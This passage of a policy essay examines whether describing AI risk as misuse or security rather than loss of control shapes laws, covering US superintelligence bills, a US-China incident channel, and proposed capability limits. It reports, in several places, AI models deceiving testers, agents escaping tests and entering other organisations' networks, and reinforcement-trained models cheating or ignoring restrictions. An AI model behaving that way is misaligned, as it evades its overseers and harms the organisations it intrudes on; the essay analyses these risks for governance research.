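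So politicians don't always stop listening when people speak frankly about extinction, and some will publicly support a campaign that does so. This is better evidence about officials than either survey provides. Still, the two Houses at Westminster alone have well over a thousand members, and those who agreed to a meeting were presumably more open to the subject than the rest. Nobody gave a similar group of legislators the same briefing with bioterrorism in place of extinction, so the key comparison is missing. A politician also risks very little by publicly supporting a campaign, and Britain's promised AI bill has stalled.

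Some campaigners who share Soares's fear recommend starting with other harms. They argue that a concrete harm gets a law passed and that an organised public then protects the law as it expands. Their favourite precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell died in 2017, aged 14, and a coroner found in 2022 that harmful online content had contributed to her death. The public campaign that followed helped produce the Act in 2023, which covers far more than content about self-harm. It gave a regulator powers over the design of online platforms, and ministers have since added new offences. After more than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, Parliament debated the question and kept it.

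The precedent is good evidence that such a law can last, but weaker evidence that it can adapt to cover loss of control. The Online Safety Act has expanded to cover more kinds of harmful content and more services, all fairly close to its original purpose. A regulator that checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm has no obvious way to find out whether a model would sabotage its developer's research, and would need different staff and powers to do so.

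Opposition to data centres held up more than $156 billion of planned construction in the United States in 2025, mostly over concerns about electricity bills, water and noise. Some of those data centres would have been used to train more capable models, so residents who have never thought about AGI may have delayed it more than anyone who argued for a pause. But developers can often build elsewhere, and residents who have kept a data centre out of their town have no particular interest in what happens at the next site.

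The two approaches may conflict less than the dispute suggests. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, warnings about catastrophe did not reduce concern about other harms, so a campaigner could probably mention both without losing much. Two bills in Congress do roughly that.

### Two bills that name superintelligence

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines "artificial superintelligence", loss-of-control scenarios and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for the likelihood of loss of control and other harms, including adversaries using the models as weapons. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as a model's code, training data and weights.

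A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stronger measure, a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. After the pause, developers would submit their plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

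| | Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Sanders–Casar (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Development | No limit | A pause until federal rules exist, then plans submitted in advance |
| Release | Only for developers that take part in the testing | Only with federal approval |
| Superintelligence | Officials draw up options for Congress, which may include nationalisation | Permanent ban |
| Loss of control | A named subject of the tests | Ban on systems that can deceive people or modify their own functions |
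| Misuse | Tests for use as a weapon | Ban on systems that help design weapons of mass destruction |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |

Both bills address the fear of losing control far better than the federal measures that officials justified on other grounds. The June 2026 order invites companies to have their models tested for hacking ability. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory and would cover whether a model might escape control. The bill sets no pass mark, which is sensible while alignment tests remain unreliable. The results would help the department advise Congress on permanent rules. Of the federal proposals described so far, only the Sanders–Casar bill would limit development.

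But the sponsors still addressed the familiar dangers. The table's entries on loss of control and misuse for the Sanders–Casar bill come from its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the warning signs that would put a system under the ban. Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is what an ordinary misuse test measures. Explaining the bill to reporters, Sanders compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl and to a pandemic. The sponsors kept the misuse measure and added others, so a critic who expects plain speech about superintelligence to replace misuse tests expects too much of it. Apart from winning votes, the sponsors had a good reason to keep the measure, because a misaligned model could also use knowledge of weapons.

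Naming the right danger doesn't guarantee a good policy instrument either. Models have deceived people in tests for years, so a ban on any system with the capacity to deceive could, if read literally, cover many models already in use. Casar said, however, that the bill would not pause all AI. The second half of the bill's definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a system could destroy humanity. A new department could narrow these terms by regulation, but much of the ban's scope would then depend on officials who have not yet been hired.

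Congress has passed neither bill. ABC News considered the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, as defenders of reframing would predict. But it also reported that legislators had struggled to agree on much less sweeping AI rules, so plain wording can't be the whole explanation. A ban with prison sentences would face fierce opposition however it was worded. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but had reservations about their remedy and wanted "a more measured approach".

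The bill had some unusual support. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Sanders had appeared at a conference on the subject alongside the Republican strategist Steve Bannon. The sponsors seem to have been looking beyond this Congress. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that they also want the issue to be a priority for Democratic presidential candidates, and quotes Sanders saying candidates have "got to start talking about it now". Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

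### The administration adopts the word

In the week the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, President Trump said at the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reports. His executive order of 29 September then made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

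For a critic of reframing, this looks at first like a natural experiment. An administration that had justified its AI policy by hacking and competition suddenly started naming superintelligence in public. If the old vocabulary had been holding better tools back, some of them should have appeared. The changes by early December 2026 were these:

| Instrument | Before September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
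|---|---|---|
| Testing of new models | Voluntary, triggered by hacking ability | The same |
| CAISI | Tests focused on national security | A new name, with the same focus |
| Federal limits on development | None | None |
| Industry's own commitments | Separate company policies | A joint voluntary accord as well |
| Chip controls | Limits on sales to China | Limits on renting chips too |
| Talks with China about AI | Agreed in May | A regular dialogue |
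| Warnings to China about incidents | No dedicated channel | A channel agreed |
| AI in military decisions | An understanding about nuclear weapons | An agreement that people must be involved in major decisions |

The table lists no new duty on American developers. Trump praised the industry accord as "morally binding" (Deadline, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026), but a company can leave an accord without penalty if it binds only morally. Testing had changed more in June, when the administration still said "AI". *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) described the June request for up to 30 days of access as a sharp change of position.

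The tighter chip rule doesn't depend on the word "superintelligence" either, because it extended existing limits.

### One agreement in two vocabularies

The measures that might help with loss of control came out of Trump's meetings with Chinese president Xi Jinping. At their Washington summit in late September, they set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

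China's government did not use the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which match almost clause for clause. The American one describes a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese one describes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The two governments could evidently agree to the same measures while using different terms. The idea of a dialogue also predated the American term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported in May that the two presidents had agreed to hold one.

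The incident channel was the newer idea, and it could be useful in a loss of control. Suppose an American company's agent breaks out of a test and gets into a Chinese electricity company's network. Engineers there see a skilled intrusion from American servers and report it as an attack. If Washington can quickly tell Beijing that the intruder is a runaway agent, explain how to recognise it and say that its developer is shutting it down, Beijing is less likely to retaliate.

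Agents have already crossed borders in this way. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. Australia is a U.S. ally and could take a relaxed view, but China might have reacted more strongly to a similar intrusion into one of its ministries.

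But the governments have published hardly any rules for using the channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. An escape that did no damage might not meet that standard, and California's reporting rule has the same weakness. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack (cited in EconoTimes).

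Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who negotiated the channel, said before the next summit that the dialogue should also cover how to test advanced models before release and keep "human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). At that summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent presented this as one of the trip's main achievements.

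That commitment covers control over weapons that governments use, not over models that companies build. It extends a commitment from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, without using the word "superintelligence", that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is broader than the earlier one but so far no more enforceable.

### Was it only a slogan?

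All of this may be a poor test of open speech, because Trump adopted the word "superintelligence" without the fear that usually goes with it. At the United Nations he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would stay ahead of China. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". If that is right, the administration used the new term to resist limits on development, not to prepare the public for them.

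Other statements support the objection. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with interest but had not discussed a specific definition (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). If they had feared that a machine might escape human control, they would probably have wanted to establish what kind of machine they meant.

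Xi makes a useful contrast. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had said much the same in Washington. The Chinese leader thus stated the concern without the word, while the American president used the word mostly without the concern. (A statement in a summit report is not a policy, and this one doesn't show how worried Xi is.)

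The objection therefore holds. The autumn of 2026 does not prove that speaking openly about AGI achieves nothing, because the administration did not try it. The episode does count against the cruder idea that officials lacked suitable tools because they could not use the words "AGI" and "superintelligence". After the president made one of those words compulsory, no federal agency gained the power to examine models for misalignment.

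Bessent's remarks are the partial exception, since he spoke about serious incidents and human command as well as about winning. In the CNBC interview where he praised the military agreement, he also said that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Someone can sincerely hold both views, but they favour different policies. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a strain on the improved relations.

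Events probably did more than vocabulary to bring about the channel and the military agreement. AI agents had broken into real organisations over the summer, and a researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September had drawn attention to the risk of extinction. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) describes growing public concern before the two presidents met. Changing the technology's name also doesn't remove the obstacle to cooperation that Sarah Kreps describes in the same article. She thinks both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI as a source of advantage makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

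The official usage may hurt people who fear superintelligence, because when every chatbot in a federal office is called "super intelligence", a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds either absurd or far more sweeping than it is. Legislators can avoid the legal problem by defining the term in each bill, as Sanders and Casar did, but they can't do much about how voters understand the word when they hear it on television.

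### Limits proposed by the companies

The heads of AI companies have been more explicit about the danger than the administration has. ABC News reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also held back some of his company's work. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Amodei warned in his announcement that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Both slowdowns were voluntary, and the companies could end them at any time.

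On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each one. Altman and Brockman defended this development limit by naming the danger it is meant to prevent, saying they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

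Such a limit needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* words, where the model gave each actual word *i* a probability *p*ᵢ beforehand, perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better model that gives each of them one in 10 has a perplexity of 10. A cap on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that language models had already passed people on this measure, so the rule would have to specify how far a model may surpass people.

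Perplexity is attractive because a laboratory can calculate it with few resources and use it to compare models of very different designs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

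Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It can make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting the next word of a newspaper article. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models by putting its effort into reinforcement learning. That could be worse than having no limit, because a model rewarded for finishing tasks can learn to cheat or ignore restrictions to finish them. Anthropic's investigation of its models' break-ins found this kind of recklessness.

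If Kaplan is right, OpenAI's proposal has a mismatch between the danger and the measure, but reframing did not cause it. OpenAI said exactly what it feared and still chose a measure that might not track it, because nobody has a good one. Anthropic is a competitor with its own reasons to prefer one measure to another, but the objection doesn't depend on its motives. OpenAI could test the objection by checking whether models with similar perplexity differ greatly in what they can do.

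By early December, neither proposal had become a binding agreement or a law. Governor Newsom's recommendations for California, which include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, are at a similar stage. The companies might also need the Defense Production Act's protection against antitrust suits. To get it, they would have to present a limit on superintelligence as a defence measure.

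## What evidence could settle the question?

So far, most of the evidence about officials' motives is what they said after the event, and most of the evidence about instruments is the published text. Neither explains why a drafter included one tool and left out another, but internal papers might. A systematic comparison of many measures and an experiment on officials would also help, though none of these could show which instrument was the right one.

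### What each view predicts

Critics argue that reframing distorts what a policy contains, while defenders argue that the policy would not exist without it. Both can be right about the same law, since talk of bioterrorism might win a bill votes and also narrow its scope. A useful study therefore has to look for evidence that we would expect under only one of these views.

| Where to look | If reframing distorted the instrument | If reframing made the instrument possible |
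|---|---|---|
| Drafting records | Drafters cut a tool aimed at loss of control because it did not match the public reason | A plainly worded version failed first, or sponsors added the clause on control once the security case had won support |
| Governments with similar powers and budgets | Those that name loss of control have tools that fit it better | Those that name it pass fewer binding measures |
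| After the wording changes | Plainer wording brings broader tools, and vaguer wording narrower ones | Offices take on loss of control under the old wording, and plainer wording costs votes |

Alternatively, money, legal powers and party control may determine the policy instrument regardless of how people describe the danger. A study is worth running only if it could produce this result.

### Process tracing

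Process tracing means reconstructing a decision step by step from documents and interviews. Political scientists use it to find causes when they have only one case and so no averages to compare. In *Process Tracing*, Bennett and Checkel classify the method's tests by how much the presence or absence of a piece of evidence should change one's mind.

A "hoop test" looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If reframing distorted the 2023 executive order, someone who helped write it must have worried about AGI beforehand, which is the first of the three conditions for distortion. If the files and interviews reveal no such person, the claim fails. Finding one proves little, because officials who worry about AGI can still write a bioweapons rule because they fear bioweapons.

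In a "smoking-gun test," a researcher looks for a clue that would be very surprising if the claim were false. Finding an email that told the order's drafters to drop a compulsory test for deception because the public case was about weapons would be strong evidence of distortion. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing such a test weakens the rival explanations without ruling them out, and failing it doesn't eliminate the claim. Most officials who drop a requirement for that kind of reason never say so in an email.

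Evidence that confirms one explanation and rules out the others is the rarest kind. Here it would have to be something like a memo recording that the drafters had the legal power, the votes and a workable test, and left the test out only because it didn't suit the announcement.

Hoop tests are less reliable if officials were hiding their motive. An adviser who sincerely fears both terrorism and loss of control has no reason to leave loss of control out of internal memos, but an official who is concealing that fear does. If the memos never mention loss of control, that is strong evidence against honest reframing but only weak evidence against concealment.

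Drafts have already been informative in one case. The early access that President Trump's order of June 2026 asks for shrank from 90 days in a draft to about a month, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported. Nothing in the press reports suggests that the administration changed its reason, cybersecurity, between the two versions. The instrument got weaker while the wording stayed put, so industry's objections explain the change better than reframing does. (The reports can't show whether anyone had proposed a test for misalignment at an earlier stage.)

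The renaming of the US AI Safety Institute might allow a cleaner test. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before. Five days later, the commerce secretary announced a different name that omitted "safety". The office's budget and legal powers are unlikely to have changed much in those five days. If a comparison of successive drafts showed that a duty was removed along with the word "safety", the change in wording would be a likely cause, though the same person may simply have disliked both.

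### The records that would help

Successive drafts show when a clause appeared or disappeared but rarely why, so researchers also need the memos in which agencies commented on each other's drafts. For example, a comment from the Commerce Department might show whether someone removed deception from the list of test results that the 2023 order required companies to report, or whether nobody had thought of including it.

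Legal advice on the available powers is just as important, because it could show whether the gap came from the order's wording or from the law. If government lawyers advised that the Defense Production Act could not support a compulsory test for deception under any description, then the statute caused the gap. They might instead have advised that the test was lawful only if the order presented it as a matter of national defence. In that case, the statute required the wording, and a court could have struck down a more plainly worded order.

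Most of the Biden White House's papers are closed. According to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the public can request them under the Presidential Records Act from 20 January 2030, five years after the administration ended. Vice President Harris's records open to requests the same day. Archivists may release some papers sooner.

After that date, records still have to wait in a queue for review. In January 2026 the National Archives (2026) gave notice that it intended to open 96 emails from Biden's vice presidency, which had ended nine years earlier. Archivists had first checked them for restricted material, including the kind of confidential advice that a study of reframing needs. The law lets an outgoing president close such advice for up to 12 years, so some of the best evidence could stay closed until January 2037, and classified papers on the chip controls could stay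 closed for longer.

Researchers can start on other records now. The first Trump administration's papers have been open to requests since 20 January 2026, according to the Trump Library's *Research Questions*. They cover the early restrictions on Huawei and SMIC, before Buchanan's group reached the White House. If officials who weren't thinking about AGI were already drafting broad controls on chips, concern about AGI explains less of the later ones. Anyone can also request the Commerce Department's files, though agencies may withhold internal advice. California publishes each amended version of a bill, so the drafting of SB 53 is easier to follow than that of any federal measure.

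The current administration's papers should become available for request in 2034, if they survive. In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and said the president need not comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. On 20 May a federal judge ruled that the White House must keep complying with it, Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reported. American Oversight, one of the groups that sued, says the order covers the National Security Council and the president's advisers. The council helped write the November 2026 chip rule, so without its papers the public may never learn why the White House took that rule away from the usual office.

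### Comparing many measures

Process tracing explains one decision at a time. To find out whether wording and instruments go together in general, researchers would have to code a large number of measures from different governments. One team would read only the stated reasons, such as preambles and ministers' speeches, and record which dangers they name. Another would read only the operative clauses, with the stated reasons removed, and record whether each measure:

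- applies to what a model does without a malicious user;
- covers models that a developer uses internally and has not released;
- lets a government stop training or use;
- pays for alignment research.

Keeping the teams apart matters because a coder who has just read a speech about bioterrorism will tend to see a bioterrorism law.

The sample has to include bills that failed. Otherwise researchers can test the critics' claim about content but not the defenders' claim that plain wording loses votes. They would then compare measures that had similar legal powers and budgets and were proposed under similar party control. The few cases people usually cite don't allow this comparison. Britain's testing body, for example, has both a security label and a large budget, so researchers can't tell from it which of them matters.

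Some of the groundwork for a study of distortion exists. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks named in reports by American states' AI committees with those in the research literature, and separately analyses the remedies that the committees considered. A study of distortion would have to link each remedy to the risk that prompted it. Databases of government measures already classify policy instruments, but coarsely. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Executive Order* files the June 2026 order under "design and testing standards", a category that would cover both a test of hacking skill and a test for sabotage. Researchers also can't classify instruments that are kept secret, such as the June order's testing framework.

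### Could software do the coding?

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, have built software that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each goal has six or seven weighted components, 31 in all. Under safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25 per cent and whistleblower protection for 10.

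The software cuts a document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model turns every passage, and the definition of every component, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that the software can calculate how similar any two are. For each component it keeps only the best-matching passage. A document's score on a goal is, in essence,

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ · max꜀ *s*(*c*, *k*),

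where *w*ₖ is the weight of component *k* and *s*(*c*, *k*) is the similarity of passage *c* to that component, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The team developed the method on 91 policies and then applied it to 883 American documents from AGORA, a database at Georgetown University. Most documents scored substantially on several goals. The 20 policies that the team had classed under safety and security averaged 53.3 on that goal and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues think the overlap is a real feature of AI policy, partly because cybersecurity belongs to both goals. The overlap complicates a study of reframing, which has to distinguish the two goals.

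The scores also measure whether a topic is present, regardless of legal force. A clause that exempts developers from testing can score as high as one that requires it. Only the highest-scoring passage counts, so a sentence in a preamble can score as high as a binding duty. Loss of control is not one of the 31 components. The nearest, human oversight, mostly concerns people supervising a system's decisions and organisations taking responsibility for them.

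The method could still be adapted, since the code is public. A researcher would score the stated reasons and the operative clauses separately, add components such as tests of a model's own conduct, and treat the difference between the two scores as a first estimate of mismatch. The California and New York laws would be a good test case, because they impose matching duties on loss of control but only California's findings mention it. The adapted method should score the two laws differently on their stated reasons and almost equally on those duties.

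People would have to judge legal force. The team also had commercial chatbots score policies, on a scale where 25 means a weak or symbolic mention and 100 means a central focus with enforceable mandates. That scale is closer to what is needed, but the chatbots' scores tended to reflect only a law's main subject. Gemini 3 Pro gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 for antitrust and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the team's own method gave it about 50 and 39. Such scoring could easily miss a clause on control in a law about weapons.

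### An experiment on officials

Even a large comparison would not show whether the wording changed the policy instrument or something else influenced both. An experiment that assigned the wording at random could settle this. Nobody appears to have run one that measured the choice of instrument, but researchers have tested how policymakers respond to different messages about AI.

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a preregistered field experiment in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information and others only described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material, signed up for a webinar or attended one. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the plain description, according to a summary republished by The Living Library, and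 expert information worked about as well. One story was about competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The two kinds of message were equally engaging in both parties, the researchers wrote in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024).

A story about competition with China drew no more attention than one about an ethical harm, which slightly weakens the case for reframing. But neither story was about AGI, and a click on a fact sheet is weak evidence of which law a legislator would vote for.

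Experience in politics doesn't seem to protect people from framing. When researchers gave Canadian members of parliament and 515 citizens the same decision problem, its framing had a larger effect on the politicians, according to Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren’t Better Decision Makers*. Such experiments usually describe the same outcomes as either gains or losses, whereas reframing AGI draws attention to a different danger. The result therefore shows only that officials are susceptible to wording in general.

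A better experiment would tell every participating official that, during a test, an AI agent left a sealed environment, entered another company's network and copied part of itself there, without any person telling it to. The experiment would randomly vary whether officials read about this as a loss of control on the way to AGI, a cybersecurity breach, or a weakness that could cost the country its lead over China. Each official would then say whether the government should act at all, and divide 100 points among possible instruments, including hacking tests, alignment tests, incident reports, export controls, subsidies, alignment research and a development limit. Before the trial, independent specialists would rate how well each instrument fits the incident.

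Defenders of reframing should expect the AGI wording to make officials less willing to act, while critics should expect the other wordings to move points away from the tools that fit. If both happened, the trial would show how much support reframing gains and how much fit it loses.

The main difficulty is finding enough officials. Suppose 55 per cent of those who read the AGI version put alignment tests first, against 40 per cent of those who read the cybersecurity version. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers would need about 175 people in each group, or 525 for three groups. The few dozen people who write White House orders are too few for such a study, but it is feasible with legislators' staff and state officials. *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee 2021), for example, drew on a national survey of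 local and state policymakers.

Adam Zelizer's work suggests a way to run such a study with fewer participants. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state legislature on four real bills each, picked at random from 16. Each legislator supplied several observations on real decisions. A similar study could brief staff on several AI bills and vary the stated danger from bill to bill. The briefings would have to describe every bill truthfully, which is possible when a bill addresses more than one danger.

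Even a good experiment would miss slower effects if it lasted only an afternoon. Years of security language may determine which specialists a government hires and which committee handles a bill.

### How far should an unchanged instrument move a reader?

Until such studies exist, people will draw conclusions from events, such as the government's adoption of the term "super intelligence" in September 2026 with no new duties for developers. Bayes' rule measures the strength of such evidence by comparing how likely the event would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

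In this example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that wording is the main obstacle to better policy instruments. A government then starts to speak openly and sincerely about loss of control, but a year later its instruments are the same. Because laws take time, the reader would put the chance of seeing no change within the year at 50 per cent even if wording had been the main obstacle, and at 90 per cent if the main obstacle had been something else.

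Out of 100 such situations, wording is the main obstacle in 50, and the instruments stay the same in 25 of those. Something else is the main obstacle in the other 50, and the instruments stay the same in 45. The reader is in one of the 70 situations without a change, and wording is the obstacle in 25 of them:

25 / (25 + 45) ≈ 36 per cent.

The reader should therefore lower their estimate from 50 per cent to 36, which is a real change but far from a refutation. A second, independent case of the same kind would lower it to about 24 per cent. A change in the instruments would have been much more informative than the lack of one, raising the estimate from 50 per cent to 25 / (25 + 5), or 83 per cent.

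The American episode justifies a far smaller update. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order changed a term but left existing law alone, and only about ten weeks had passed by early December. Even a reader convinced that wording matters would have put the chance of no new instrument by then at, say, 96 per cent, against 98 per cent for a reader who thinks it doesn't. The absence of one therefore moves a reader who was 50 per cent confident that wording matters to 48 / (48 + 49), or about 49 per cent.

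Giella reports that Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". The federal and state governments now use different labels for the same technology, but they already differed in party, powers and policy, so comparing them would reveal little about the label's effect on policy.

### What no study can settle

Even if the archives open, the experiment works and everyone agrees on how reframing affected each policy, people could still disagree about whether the reframing was a mistake.

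Suppose, with invented numbers, that an openly worded law against loss of control has a 10 per cent chance of passing, while a reframed law against misuse has a 60 per cent chance. Pursuing the open law is the better choice only if it would be worth more than six times as much as the reframed one. If each law would cut the risk it addresses by a tenth, and the two catastrophes would be equally bad, loss of control would have to be more than six times as likely as a catastrophe from misuse.

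Records and experiments could improve estimates of which laws would pass. They can't establish how likely a catastrophic loss of control is, because experts disagree enormously and there are no past cases to count. The assumption that each law cuts its risk by a tenth is no better supported. Alignment tests are immature, and a limit on development might reduce the danger a great deal or might let a less careful developer take the lead.

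A drafter could drop a clause for a bad reason and still produce a better law, if misuse is the greater danger or if the clause would never have worked. It is also possible for a drafter to say exactly what worries them and get the instrument they asked for, only to find that it does nothing to keep an AI system under control.
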